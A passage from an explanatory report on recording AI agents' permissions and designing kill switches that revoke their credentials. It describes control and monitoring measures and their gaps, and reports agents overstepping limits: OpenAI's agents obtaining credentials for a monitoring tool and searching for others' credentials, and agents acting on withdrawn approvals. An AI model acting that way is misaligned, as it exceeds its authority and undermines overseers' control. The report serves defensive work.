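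where end(*h*) is the time the grant expired or the time somebody revoked it, whichever came first. In words, every grant in the chain had begun, had not yet ended and covered the action at that moment. If the agent had several chains of delegation, one valid chain is normally enough.

Each part of the test refers to time *t*, so an investigator who looks up the current permissions applies a different test. Suppose a user, Maria, gives her assistant grant g-03, and the assistant passes part of it to an export agent as g-17. Both grants run until 18:00. The export agent exports a file at 14:02. At 14:05 an administrator removes `files:export` from g-17, leaving `files:read`. An investigator opens the policy at 16:00, finds no permission to export and concludes that the agent broke the rules.

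The conclusion is wrong, because scope(g-17, 14:02) included exporting and scope(g-17, 16:00) didn't. The investigator may now waste time looking for a fault in a gateway that worked correctly. Conversely, if the administrator had widened the scope at 14:05, an earlier unauthorized export would look legitimate at 16:00.

A shutdown makes this error much more likely. After a responder revokes all of an agent's grants, the current policy permits it nothing, so all its past actions look forbidden to someone who checks only that policy.

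### The log line before and after

A typical action log might contain this line for the export:

```
time=14:02:00 agent=export-agent action=export_file file=forecast.xlsx result=allowed
```

With an authority record, which captures what the agent was permitted to do when it acted and on whose grant, the entry would look something like this:

```
time=14:02:00 agent=export-agent action=export_file file=forecast.xlsx result=allowed
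grant=g-17 granted_by=assistant scope=files:read,files:export valid=09:00-18:00
upstream=g-03 granted_by=user:maria scope=files:read,files:export valid=08:30-18:00
policy=v41 revocation_checked=14:01:58 decided_by=gateway-2
```

The investigator can now apply most of the test without consulting the current policy. The policy version identifies the rules the gateway applied, even if somebody later changes what `files:export` means. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes a similar sample entry that ties a tool call to the credential, the plan and the policy version behind it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes also recording the specific policy clauses that produced the decision.

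The gateway last checked for revocations two seconds before the export, so the entry wouldn't show a revocation made in that gap. To rule one out, the investigator still has to compare the entry with the issuer's own list of revocations.

The entry also lists the whole scope, including the permission to read files, which this action didn't need. Knowing the whole scope helps in assessing the possible damage. *CreepScope* (2026), which measures access that stays usable after its legitimate use has ended, points out that every call in a log can be permitted while the agent keeps a dangerous permission for several more steps. A log of calls alone won't show permissions the agent had but didn't use.

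A grant number in the agent's log is only a claim until the issuer's records confirm it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with a firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment through the issuer before the agent sends it. The records are invented for teaching, and three of the emails turn out differently:

- For one email, the agent's log names a grant. The issuer's log shows that a user approved the grant for that recipient and attachment, and the mail gateway's log shows delivery four seconds later. The email met the policy.
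- For another, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window. The issuer's log is complete and holds no matching grant, so the email violated the policy.
- For a third, the agent's log names no grant, and the issuer lost its log for that hour while moving to new storage. Nobody can decide whether the email met the policy.

The second and third emails differ mainly in whether the issuer's log is complete. A grant's absence from the log is evidence against the agent only if the log would have recorded that grant.

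Zhao's example also defines scope more strictly than the log entry above. The grant has to name the recipient and include a fingerprint of the attachment, so permission to send one document doesn't cover another. Zhao notes that the minimum audit fields in a current draft standard for agent authorization include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. An entry that met only this minimum could show that the agent had permission to send email, but might not show that it had permission to send the particular email it sent.

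### What the incident-reporting proposals would record

Three proposals ask for information about permissions, in increasing detail.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools so that investigators can find out why an agent caused harm. For each tool, the developer should record how the agent gained access, such as with the user's credentials, with the developer's, or by creating its own account. A responder could use that record to decide where to start revoking access. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. Copilot already had access to the inbox, so the question was why it followed the email's instructions, and they ask for information about its reasoning and defences rather than its permissions.

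*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to propose what a report on a compromised agent should contain. It treats an incident as a trajectory, a sequence of steps that each need recording. The report would include the agent's identity, the chain of delegation from whoever started the task, and the tokens the agent used. For each tool call, it would also show whether the agent was using a user's permissions or had its own identity.

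Surapani and colleagues come closest to describing an authority record. Their list includes the delegation chain, the scope, the validity period and the token's contents. They also want the rule that matched, the approval status, and the state of the whole chain at the time of the call, not just the final token.

| Proposal | What it would record about permission | What the validity test still needs |
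|---|---|---|
| Ezell and colleagues | How the agent gained access to each tool | The scope, start and end of the grant, and any upstream grants |
| Pustozerova and colleagues | Identity, delegation chain and tokens | When each delegation began and ended, and the scope if the token doesn't state it |
| Surapani and colleagues | Chain, scope, validity, token contents and policy decision | Any revocation that the checkpoint hadn't yet received |

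None of these records should contain a working token, since a serial number or fingerprint identifies it just as well.

### When the identity system's history is enough

An organisation may already have this information, because its identity system (the issuer and the directory of accounts) often keeps a history of who had which permission and when. In the 14:02 example, a history showing that g-17 lost `files:export` at 14:05 would correct the investigator's mistake without any change to the action log. Janssen's criterion allows for this, because the missing information can be in any equivalent form.

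The objection holds if the agent has its own account, the history keeps old values as well as the dates of changes, and every server asks the issuer before it accepts a request. The clocks also have to agree closely enough to put the action and the change in the right order. Under those conditions, an authority record mostly saves the investigator from joining two logs. But several common arrangements defeat the history:

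- **Shared accounts.** The history establishes what the account could do, but not which of the agents sharing it exported the file.
- **Cached decisions.** The history contains the time of a revocation at the issuer. A server may have relied on an older answer, so the history can't explain why it accepted a later request.
- **Overwritten policies.** Some systems keep only the current rules. Even a full history of scopes won't help if `files:read` covers a folder and someone has since moved other files into it.
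- **Permissions stored elsewhere.** Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own machines. It keeps its permission settings in a local file, which a company's identity system may know nothing about. OpenClaw does keep backup copies of earlier settings, but a backup may not match the settings at the moment of a particular action.
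- **Other organisations.** A company can't search a partner's history.

Organisational boundaries look like the hardest of these to deal with. Surapani and colleagues find that existing methods for tracing an action to its source work reasonably well inside one organisation but fail between organisations, where nobody holds the whole record. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, similarly argue that an organisation can govern all its own agents but loses that control once they work with other people's. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a possible dispute in which one company's agent delegates a task to another's, the task causes harm, and the companies disagree about whether anyone authorised it. A neutral party would then need a record that doesn't depend on trusting either side.

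### Tampering and missing entries

The agent is a poor choice to write the authority record. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular open-source agents and found that all four enforce file access at the same privilege level as they process input. An attacker who takes over such an agent through a malicious message might be able to edit any log the agent keeps. A log kept outside the agent isn't automatically safe either, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

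Many designs protect the log with a hash chain, in which each record includes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the record before it. If someone alters or removes an old record, the later hashes no longer match. Someone with full control of the log could still rewrite all of it and compute new hashes. Only a copy of the latest hash kept outside the system would expose a complete rewrite, so *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, lets operators store one there.

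An intact log can still be misleading. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that storing a record's hash on a blockchain can prove that the record existed at a certain time and hasn't changed, but not that the action was authorized or that the record is true.

A hash chain also doesn't reveal an action that nobody recorded. *Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed permissions, claims that an auditor can verify both the integrity and the completeness of its log without trusting the operator. That seems reasonable for decisions that passed through the system. For actions that took another route, Zhao proposes comparing the log with a second one that the agent doesn't write and can't avoid, such as the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

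In *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a separate program called a broker writes the authorization record before it runs an operation and adds the result afterwards. If the first write fails, the broker refuses to run the operation, so a logging fault stops the agent. A crash between the two writes leaves a permission with no recorded outcome, which is easier to investigate than an outcome with no recorded permission. The prototype's measurements left out the step of forcing each record onto disk, which is needed for the latest records to survive a crash.

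### Privacy and storage

The three lines added to the export entry total just over 200 characters. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would add about two megabytes a day, or less than a gigabyte a year. Signatures and hashes might multiply that several times, but the total would still be small.

The other records that investigators would like to keep are much larger. Pustozerova and colleagues want the full text given to the model, stored so that nobody can alter it. At 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes, unrelated to access tokens), a single call to the model would take up roughly 400,000 characters, about 2,000 times the size of the authority fields. The full text is also likely to contain far more personal information.

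There is good reason to keep records of an agent's permissions and logs of its conversations for different periods. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some Anthropic and OpenAI customers could arrange for no retention. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months, which may run out before anyone notices an attack that built up slowly. An organisation could delete the conversations on schedule and keep the permission records for years.

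Authority records still contain personal data, because they name users and their arguments may include customers or file names. *Mandato* stores hashes in place of sensitive arguments, so that the organisation can later prove what a value was without keeping it in the log. A simple hash of an email address gives little protection, because someone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. To prevent this, the system has to mix in a secret random value before hashing. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents of records and makes old contents permanently unreadable, while keeping the decision and its place in the hash chain.

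*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that auditors should see policy versions and credential scopes, while a person affected by an action should see only that action, its claimed basis, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy.

### What disappears with a deleted identity

Deleting an agent's identity during a shutdown can remove the information needed to understand its logs. Depending on the product, deletion may erase the account's permissions, its group memberships and its owner's name. The action log may then refer to the agent by an identifier that no longer matches any account.

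Deleting an agent's account can also make a missing grant ambiguous. When the issuer's records are complete, an investigator who finds no grant can conclude that the agent acted without permission. But if the grants were deleted with the account, the agent may have had permission all along. The third email in Zhao's example is ambiguous in the same way, except that here the responder caused the ambiguity by deleting the account.

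Gruber and Hilgert's inventory of OpenClaw gives an idea of how much can go at once on a single machine. They compared copies of the disk before and after each of a series of actions, using one version of the software on Linux. Most of what they found is in one hidden directory:

- the permission settings and their backups;
- tokens and API keys;
- conversations and tool calls;
- scheduled tasks;
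- a record of work passed to sub-agents.

Deleting this directory to remove the credentials also deletes the permission history and the list of timers that may still need stopping. Running the agent again wouldn't reliably restore the evidence, because the model can choose different tools for the same input.

A copy of the directory preserves all this but also duplicates any working tokens, so responders have to revoke those tokens and restrict access to the copy. Suspending the identity at the issuer instead of deleting it keeps the records there. When to save the records during the shutdown depends on the design of the kill switch.

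### Permission and intention

The validity test shows what a system had permitted, which may differ from what anyone wanted. If Maria had asked only for a summary of the forecast, the export at 14:02 would still pass, because the grant covered it. Conversely, the user may well have wanted the agent to send Zhao's second email, but there was no valid grant.

According to Surapani and colleagues, a signed record can prove that the holder of a certain key approved a grant, but not that a person understood and intended the particular action that followed, because a model's reasoning lies between the task the person approved and the tool call. They don't expect more cryptography to close this gap. A person could approve each consequential action separately, but Zhao notes that even a complete record of an approval doesn't show what the approver understood.

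The message board that OpenAI's agents built with their shared credential is a real example of agents using valid permission in an unplanned way. Even a perfect authority record would have shown the early messages as permitted. Investigators could have spotted the problem only by comparing the agents' actions with the credential's purpose, which is a reason to record the task beside the grant. That comparison still takes judgement. If Maria had asked her assistant to "get the forecast ready for the board", reasonable people could disagree about whether that included exporting it.

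## How kill switches that revoke credentials are designed

A responder can revoke only the credentials they know about, so much of the work on a kill switch has to be done in advance. The organisation has to give each agent its own identity, record which credentials it holds and has passed on, keep credentials short-lived, and put the controls where no agent can reach them.

### Preparing for a shutdown

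Separate identities let a responder suspend one agent and leave the others running. In December 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026). An agent shared by a team is harder to cut off. If five colleagues have each connected the same agent to their own files, a responder must revoke five grants. South notes that no popular protocol supports shared agents.

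Surapani and colleagues want an organisation to record each agent's owner, purpose and permitted tools, and whether it may create sub-agents. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, adds a record of what each agent has started, including delegated work, scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. A responder needs both records to find work the agent has already set up, such as a job scheduled for midnight, and to know what else it could do.

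Surapani and colleagues would also revoke credentials routinely, such as when a task ends or somebody removes a tool or changes the agent's prompt. An organisation that does this regularly will probably discover a broken revocation path before an emergency.

Short lifetimes limit what anyone can do with a credential that the responder misses. In the VERA paper, Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for

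*v* × (*TTL* + *δ*)

operations after a revocation, where *v* is the rate of calls, *TTL* is the token's lifetime and *δ* is the delay before the revocation reaches the servers. At one call per second and with a five-second delay, the budget is 3,605 calls for one-hour tokens and 305 for five-minute tokens.

Lu also requires that agents can't modify the records or the shutdown controls. The switch's own credentials therefore belong in a system that no agent can access.

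### The shutdown in order

Suppose an online shop's refund agent starts paying refunds that nobody requested. It has an access token and a refresh token for the customer database, and it reaches the payment service through a gateway. It has also started a sub-agent that writes to customers, and scheduled a batch of refunds for midnight. The order below combines Lu's pattern for a coordinated shutdown with Zhu and Wang's rule of stopping new grants before dealing with existing ones:

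1. Block new grants. The responder suspends the agent's identity at the issuer, so the agent can't renew its access token, widen its scope or authorize another sub-agent. It still has its current token.
2. Deny calls at the gateways. The payment gateway refuses every request from the agent. This is probably the quickest way to stop the refunds, and the responder can easily reverse it after a false alarm.
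3. Revoke refresh tokens, access tokens and keys. This includes any credentials the agent picked up along the way. The responder notes the serial number or fingerprint of each one and the time.
4. Stop sub-agents, queues and schedules. The responder cancels the midnight batch and takes the sub-agent through the same steps, since it may have its own credentials.
5. End the process, after turning off any supervisor program that would restart it.
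6. Save the evidence, including logs, authority records, task lists and a copy of the disk.
7. Test that each service refuses each credential.

Some evidence has to be saved before step 6. A well-designed switch would export the agent's permissions before the first step changes them. It would also copy the tokens to a restricted place before ending the process, because ending it may destroy the only copy of a token that the responder needs for a revocation request.

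The tests in step 7 can mislead if the responder runs them from a network they have just blocked, because the request never reaches the service and a working token appears to be revoked. The responder needs a machine that can still reach the service and a harmless request, such as reading one test record. The test confirms revocation only if the service replies that it rejects the credential. A successful test of a refresh token produces a new access token, which the responder then has to revoke.

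Each test also has to cover every gateway, since one may have missed a revocation that the others received. In the monitoring program that Liu and colleagues wrote for their paper on revocation notices, a detected violation still counts even if the gateway later receives the notice.

Lu has an independent verifier check for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. The agents and the software that carried out the shutdown can't change the verifier's criteria or records. A successful check confirms only the conditions it covered. Before anyone restarts the agent, Lu also wants a check of its configuration and a review of any saved state it will reuse. If the refund agent has written a bad instruction into shared memory, a new copy with new credentials could start paying the same refunds.

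Companies that deal with an agent also need to know when it has been shut down. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal controls into agents' systems, explains that revocation ends an agent's actual authority but not necessarily its apparent authority. At common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith without notice of the revocation. Under the proposal, revoking a lead agent would automatically invalidate its sub-agents' credentials and notify each counterparty. The system would record when each notice arrived, which would limit the period in dispute.

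An organisation can rehearse a shutdown before giving an agent access to anything important. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for a "stand-down drill", which checks that agents told to stop have stopped working and can no longer reach any system. The drill has to involve agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what agents do together.

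### Revoking first or killing first

Killing the process first has three advantages: the operator controls the machine, the effect is immediate, and the agent can't react to losing its access. But every copied credential keeps working until somebody revokes it, and the kill may also trigger a job set to run when the agent becomes inactive.

Revoking credentials before stopping the agent also disables any copies of them, but the agent keeps running while its requests begin to fail. Santos-Grueiro tested how agents respond to this in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. After coding agents had fixed a bug and prepared to publish the result, the test program withdrew their approval for the live service without telling them. When the service refused them, they published to a separate test environment in 11 of 12 cases. That was acceptable because their instructions named it as a fallback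 and they had separate permission for it. But an agent that loses one route may well try another, and OpenAI's agents searched for other people's credentials.

The best default seems to be to deny calls at the gateways first, then revoke the credentials and kill the process almost together. With preparation, a program can do this within seconds. Killing the process first makes sense if the agent reaches services without a gateway and is doing damage every second, or if it is collecting credentials faster than the responder can revoke them.

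Pausing the process is a useful compromise because most operating systems can freeze a program while keeping its memory. The agent stops acting, but the responder can still recover its tokens. However, a frozen agent also stops sending signals, which can cause another problem.

### A job that starts when the agent goes silent

Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. Such a program can have an innocent purpose, such as starting a backup copy when the main one crashes. In the refund example, killing the agent might start a second agent that works through the same list of refunds.

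Lu proposes disabling the waiting task before stopping the agent. If the service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over first. If the agent's signal passes through the gateway or depends on one of its tokens, denying calls or revoking the token will stop the signal just as killing the agent would. In that case, the responder should disable the waiting task even earlier, before step 2.

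This works only for tasks the responder knows about. An agent could have left a task on a machine that appears in no record, which is a good reason to revoke credentials before ending the process. The hidden task would still start, but it could do little if every service refused the agent's credentials, unless it had credentials of its own.

Lu designed the pattern for environments where researchers evaluate AI systems, and the article doesn't report a test of it. Lu acknowledges that the pattern needs reliable records and services that support cancellation, and that responders may have to interrupt unrelated work if the records are incomplete.

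### Permission that ends by itself

With heartbeat credentials, sub-agents lose their authority once the parent agent stops proving that it is running. If the parent signals every 30 seconds and is allowed three missed signals, this would happen within about 90 seconds of a kill, even if nobody had a list of the sub-agents.

Renewing credentials only while the parent agent keeps sending a signal protects against a forgotten sub-agent better than against a misbehaving parent, which can keep sending the signal while it does damage. The operator therefore also needs a way to refuse renewal. A network fault can also cut off healthy agents. A longer grace period prevents this, but it also keeps credentials valid for longer after a kill.

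In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) instead ties permission to part of a task. In his example, a coding agent is adding a timeout setting to one file and briefly needs to edit a second. His program, Portico, gives the agent a temporary handle that stands for permission to use the second file. When the tests pass, Portico withdraws the handle and refuses any later attempt to use it. The file's name is still in the agent's conversation, but the agent can't use the file without a new grant.

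He compared Portico with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In the withdrawal tests, agents completed their tasks equally well with both. Portico then refused all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other version allowed all ten. The tests were small and controlled, but they suggest that withdrawing permissions early needn't prevent an agent from finishing its work. Early withdrawal also leaves fewer permissions to revoke in an emergency.

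Portico requires someone to specify in advance which permissions each part of a task needs and what event ends them, and every tool call must pass through it. The tests handled one request at a time. Santos-Grueiro notes that if several requests ran at once, the system would have to check the handle again immediately before each effect. Otherwise, withdrawing permission would stop new requests but not those already running.

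### Checking permission as the effect happens

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* is about the check made immediately before an agent's action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for three agent products in use, all describing flaws that developers had since fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewrite of the approved script.

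His program, CommitGate, works with the service that makes the change. At the moment of the change, it requires one complete justification with five parts:

- a live grant;
- current versions of the facts behind the approval;
- completion of any earlier steps;
- an exact match between the request and the approved effect;
- a permitted route for the request.

A check must take all the details it relies on from the same approval. Suppose someone approves an edit to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone approves an edit to that version but later withdraws the approval. A careless check could combine the live approval for version 7 with the current version number from the withdrawn approval, and so allow an edit to version 8 that no live approval covers.

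In the publishing test, a service that checked only whether the files had changed accepted all 12 releases after their approvals were gone, while the protected service accepted none. In a test with LangChain, another framework for building agents, the added check blocked 28 writes that the ordinary version had allowed. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

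Santos-Grueiro also tested whether telling an agent that it no longer has approval is enough to stop it. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized effects with GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet, but fewer with Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five models mostly went ahead, even when they could have checked and found the change. Notices are worth sending, but a kill switch can't depend on the agent obeying them.

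The main obstacle is that each service has to build in the check. The check misses effects that go through another service and relevant facts that the policy leaves out. It also can't take back information the agent has already disclosed.

### Gateways, bound tokens and wider revocation

A company can protect an unmodified service with a gateway that keeps the real key away from the agent, as in South's design. But one gateway may hold keys for hundreds of agents and services. An intruder who takes over the gateway gets every key, and responders would then have to replace them all.

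Where there is no gateway, tokens bound to one client by proof of possession offer some protection, since a copy is useless without the private key that signs each request. The key is safest in hardware that prevents it from being copied, so a thief can't take it along with the token. But an intruder who controls the agent's program may be able to sign requests in advance unless the server requires a fresh value for each one.

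If nobody knows which tokens an agent has, a responder could use the command in Parecki's proposal for global token revocation, but this would also log the user out everywhere. Liu and colleagues point out that the proposal distinguishes a successful request from completed revocation, and lets the issuer send a notification when it has finished. Completion means that the issuer has revoked the tokens and will require a new login, but it doesn't establish that any gateway has started refusing calls.

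Replacing the signing key is the last resort when a thief can forge tokens. Organisations should write a separate emergency procedure for this, in which servers drop the old key immediately. In a routine replacement, servers usually accept the old key for a while so that existing tokens keep working, and a thief could use that time to keep forging tokens. Using different signing keys for different groups of agents would limit how many legitimate agents lose access.

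### What current products cover

Products marketed as kill switches cover different parts of the sequence. Okta, which sells identity systems, documents the limits of its own most clearly. According to its help page as of June 2026, administrators must manually deactivate the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server (the issuer). The agent then can't get new tokens, but existing tokens remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. Deactivating the issuer would presumably also affect any other agents that use it.

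Suspicious behaviour doesn't trigger Okta's switch, though Okta plans to add automatic triggers. It advises customers who need a near-real-time response to set up alerts in their security-monitoring software and keep a written procedure for responders.

Until August 2026, GitHub's emergency controls applied to all of a user's credentials at once, which could revoke more than necessary. According to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*, administrators can now choose one type, for example deleting a user's personal access tokens without touching the keys they use to log in to servers. They can do this for one user or a whole organisation, and GitHub records each action in the audit log. The controls still don't distinguish between agents, so if a person has given three agents separate personal access tokens, deleting that type of token cuts off all three.

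The available descriptions of the other two products are mostly the companies' own claims. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that it blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the shutdown order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios doesn't cite a test. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the security company CrowdStrike claims that its AI Kill Switch can terminate an agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the company network, none of which revokes a token.

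The third column of this table is partly an inference from these descriptions:

| Product | Main steps it covers | What may still work afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta for AI Agents | Blocking new grants | Existing tokens, until expiry or separate revocation | Okta's documentation |
| GitHub's credential controls | Revoking tokens and keys | Other types of credential, and credentials for other services | GitHub's announcement of the feature |
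| MuleSoft Agent Kill Switch | Denying calls and blocking credentials | Access that doesn't pass through MuleSoft | Company claims reported by Axios |
| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | Ending the process and cutting its network access | Copies of tokens on machines outside the company | Company claims reported by Cybernews |

A company might need to coordinate several of these products to complete the sequence. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026), Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout says AWS can give an agent an identity, restrict it and record its actions. She thinks agents spread across several clouds and platforms, each with separate controls, are harder to govern, and doesn't think the industry has fully solved this.

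### Stopping more than the agent

The most common objection to kill switches is that they can cause an outage worse than the incident. In *AI Kill Switches*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage, and compare disconnecting one chip with disconnecting a whole data centre. Before ordering a shutdown, officials may need to know where the incident comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to verify that it worked.

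Those questions favour revoking one credential over shutting down a platform, provided the responder has found the right one. A data executive at the software company ThoughtSpot similarly argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that companies should know which credentials and network paths an agent can reach, and be able to revoke its access to one system without affecting anything else. But Feldgoise and colleagues accept that an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may justify broader and more disruptive action. If responders can't tell which credentials it has taken, revoking only the known ones may leave it with access.

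Frequent stops can also weaken the switch. In *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, an article in the Finnish trade publication ETN, the security company Check Point warns that users may start to work around controls that interrupt them too readily. Check Point would immediately stop an agent that an attacker had taken over, but would redirect one that was pursuing its task too eagerly. In the company's own experiments, offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking their actions, and agents given one finished their tasks almost as often as agents with no controls. The tests took place in a research setting, and Check Point has a product idea to promote.

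### When a gateway loses contact

No protocol can deliver a revocation to a gateway that is cut off from the issuer. The designer has to decide in advance whether such a gateway continues to accept calls (failing open) or refuses them (failing closed). Suppose a company has 200 healthy agents and one that a responder has just revoked, and the link is down for ten minutes. A gateway that fails open lets the revoked agent keep making calls for up to ten more minutes, while one that fails closed also blocks the 200 healthy agents.

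Security tests can make failing closed look better than it is, because a gateway that refuses every call never lets a revoked one through. When Liu and colleagues compare designs, they therefore count both the revoked calls that get through and the service that legitimate agents lose.

A gateway could allow routine reads for a few minutes after losing contact but refuse payments and deletions at once. This seems better than one rule for every action, although even reads are harmful if the agent is stealing data.

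### Who may press the switch

An intruder or a disgruntled employee could do serious damage with a switch that can stop every agent in a company. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, describes a similar problem in public policy, warning that proposals for kill switch laws leave it dangerously unclear who may use a switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified.

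Inside a company, the simplest protection is to require stronger safeguards for actions with wider effects. One responder could suspend a single agent for an hour, while stopping all agents or replacing a signing key might need two people. Requiring two people for every stop would be a mistake, because the second person may be asleep when the first alarm comes. A log that the person using the switch can't edit would discourage misuse, and a tested way to restore access would limit the damage.

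### Damage before anyone acts

A person or an automated system must decide when to use a kill switch. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that the hard part is identifying the right agent in time to stop it and proving afterwards what it did. Detection is unreliable. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring by running 40 simulated attacks ten times each, and that the monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. The figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, so they may not describe the company's current monitoring.

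After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told its responders to pause an agent's activity unless they could identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is a sensible default because responders stop the agent when they are unsure. But at one call per second, an agent can make 1,800 calls in 30 minutes, about six times the earlier figure of 305 calls for a five-minute token. Once token lifetimes are short, deciding faster prevents more calls than shortening the lifetimes further.

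Automatic triggers remove some of the delay. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes circuit breakers, which halt an agent when it exceeds a limit such as a spending cap. It also lists products, including ServiceNow AI Control Tower, that can revoke an agent's permissions when they detect a policy violation. OpenAI is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. When shutdown is automatic, a false alarm can cause an outage without anyone deciding to act, so automation seems safest for narrow actions that are easy to reverse, such as denying one agent's calls at a gateway.

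A rate limit on calls helps even when detection fails. If the refund agent could issue only one refund a minute, it would issue 30 in half an hour instead of 1,800.

### Whether narrow permissions matter more

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, regards the kill switch as a distraction from better engineering. In a blog post of 23 November 2026, he argued for systems that control outcomes "regardless of what's running inside them" (covered for Reuters in Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*). He compared the kill switch to a car's emergency brake, a last resort. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* quotes his rule that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer.

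Garman has a commercial interest in this argument because AWS sells the controls he recommends, but he is right about the order of priorities. An agent that can only read one folder can't pay refunds, even if the responder arrives late, and shutting it down may involve revoking only one credential. Isolation also helps by limiting where a stolen credential can work.

Good engineering reduces the need for an emergency shutdown, but Garman's comparison doesn't eliminate that need. OpenAI gave its agents nominally narrow permissions intended to isolate them, but responders still had to revoke far more access than anyone had meant to grant. Van der Hout adds that when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent software and the controls, customers need independent ways to test whether the controls work.

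## Whether organisations can cut an agent off, and what rules ask of them

Most figures on how quickly organisations can revoke an agent's access come from surveys paid for by companies that sell ways to do it. The most direct figure is in Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), a press release about a survey of 900 senior technology leaders. It reports that only 6% of respondents can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, and that 17% give each agent its own identity. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, including their identities and permissions, so low figures help its business.

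Opinion Matters, a research company, ran the survey in October 2026 with 600 respondents in the United States and 300 in the United Kingdom, across six sectors. The release omits the wording of the questions and how the respondents were found. If they were a random sample, the margin of error on the 6% would be only about 1.6 percentage points either way, but the wording could matter much more. One respondent might answer yes because they can disable an agent's account within an hour, while another might answer no because one old database would take a day. It's also unclear whether any of them had ever timed a revocation.

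According to the release, 58% of respondents in the same survey had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident, which makes the 6% more worrying. Even if everyone in the 6% was among them, about nine in ten of those who had revoked access don't claim they can do it within an hour. Experience may have made them more cautious about claiming this than people who have never tried.

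### Why the surveys disagree

Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), based on a survey of security chiefs, gives much higher figures. It reports that 26% of companies revoke rogue agents' access within minutes, and that 55% can revoke an agent's access within hours after a breach. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between 26% within minutes and 6% within an hour. The two companies asked different people, who may have understood "revoke" differently. Okta's own kill switch blocks new tokens but leaves existing ones valid, so a security chief could reasonably report access as revoked while the agent still has it.

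By contrast, a third survey, by the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that organisations take 2.5 days on average to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials, API keys and secrets used in software pipelines, according to Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026). At one call per second, an agent could make 216,000 calls in that time. However, the figure also covers credentials that agents don't use, and a few very slow organisations could raise the average. The survey also found that 53% of engineers log agents' actions under their own identities or personal access tokens. Revoking one of those tokens could cut off the engineer too, which may be one reason for the delay.

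The figures for separate identities differ less than they seem to. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a survey in which 36% of organisations assign an agent its own dedicated identity, about twice Gravitee's 17%. In the same survey, 43% use shared accounts and 31% let agents work under a person's identity. The answers add up to more than 100% because many organisations use several methods. A company that gives separate identities to only some of its agents could count towards the 36% but not the 17%.

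Other surveys asked what organisations do rather than how fast they do it:

- In a survey by the identity company Aembit, disabling identities or revoking tokens was the most common technique, at 49%, while 42% reported shutting down the computing environment where the agent runs (Woollacott, in *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*). The second technique leaves tokens valid, and the published figures don't show how many respondents use both.
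- In a survey by Delinea, which sells access controls, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) adds that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need longer to end a session that is already open.

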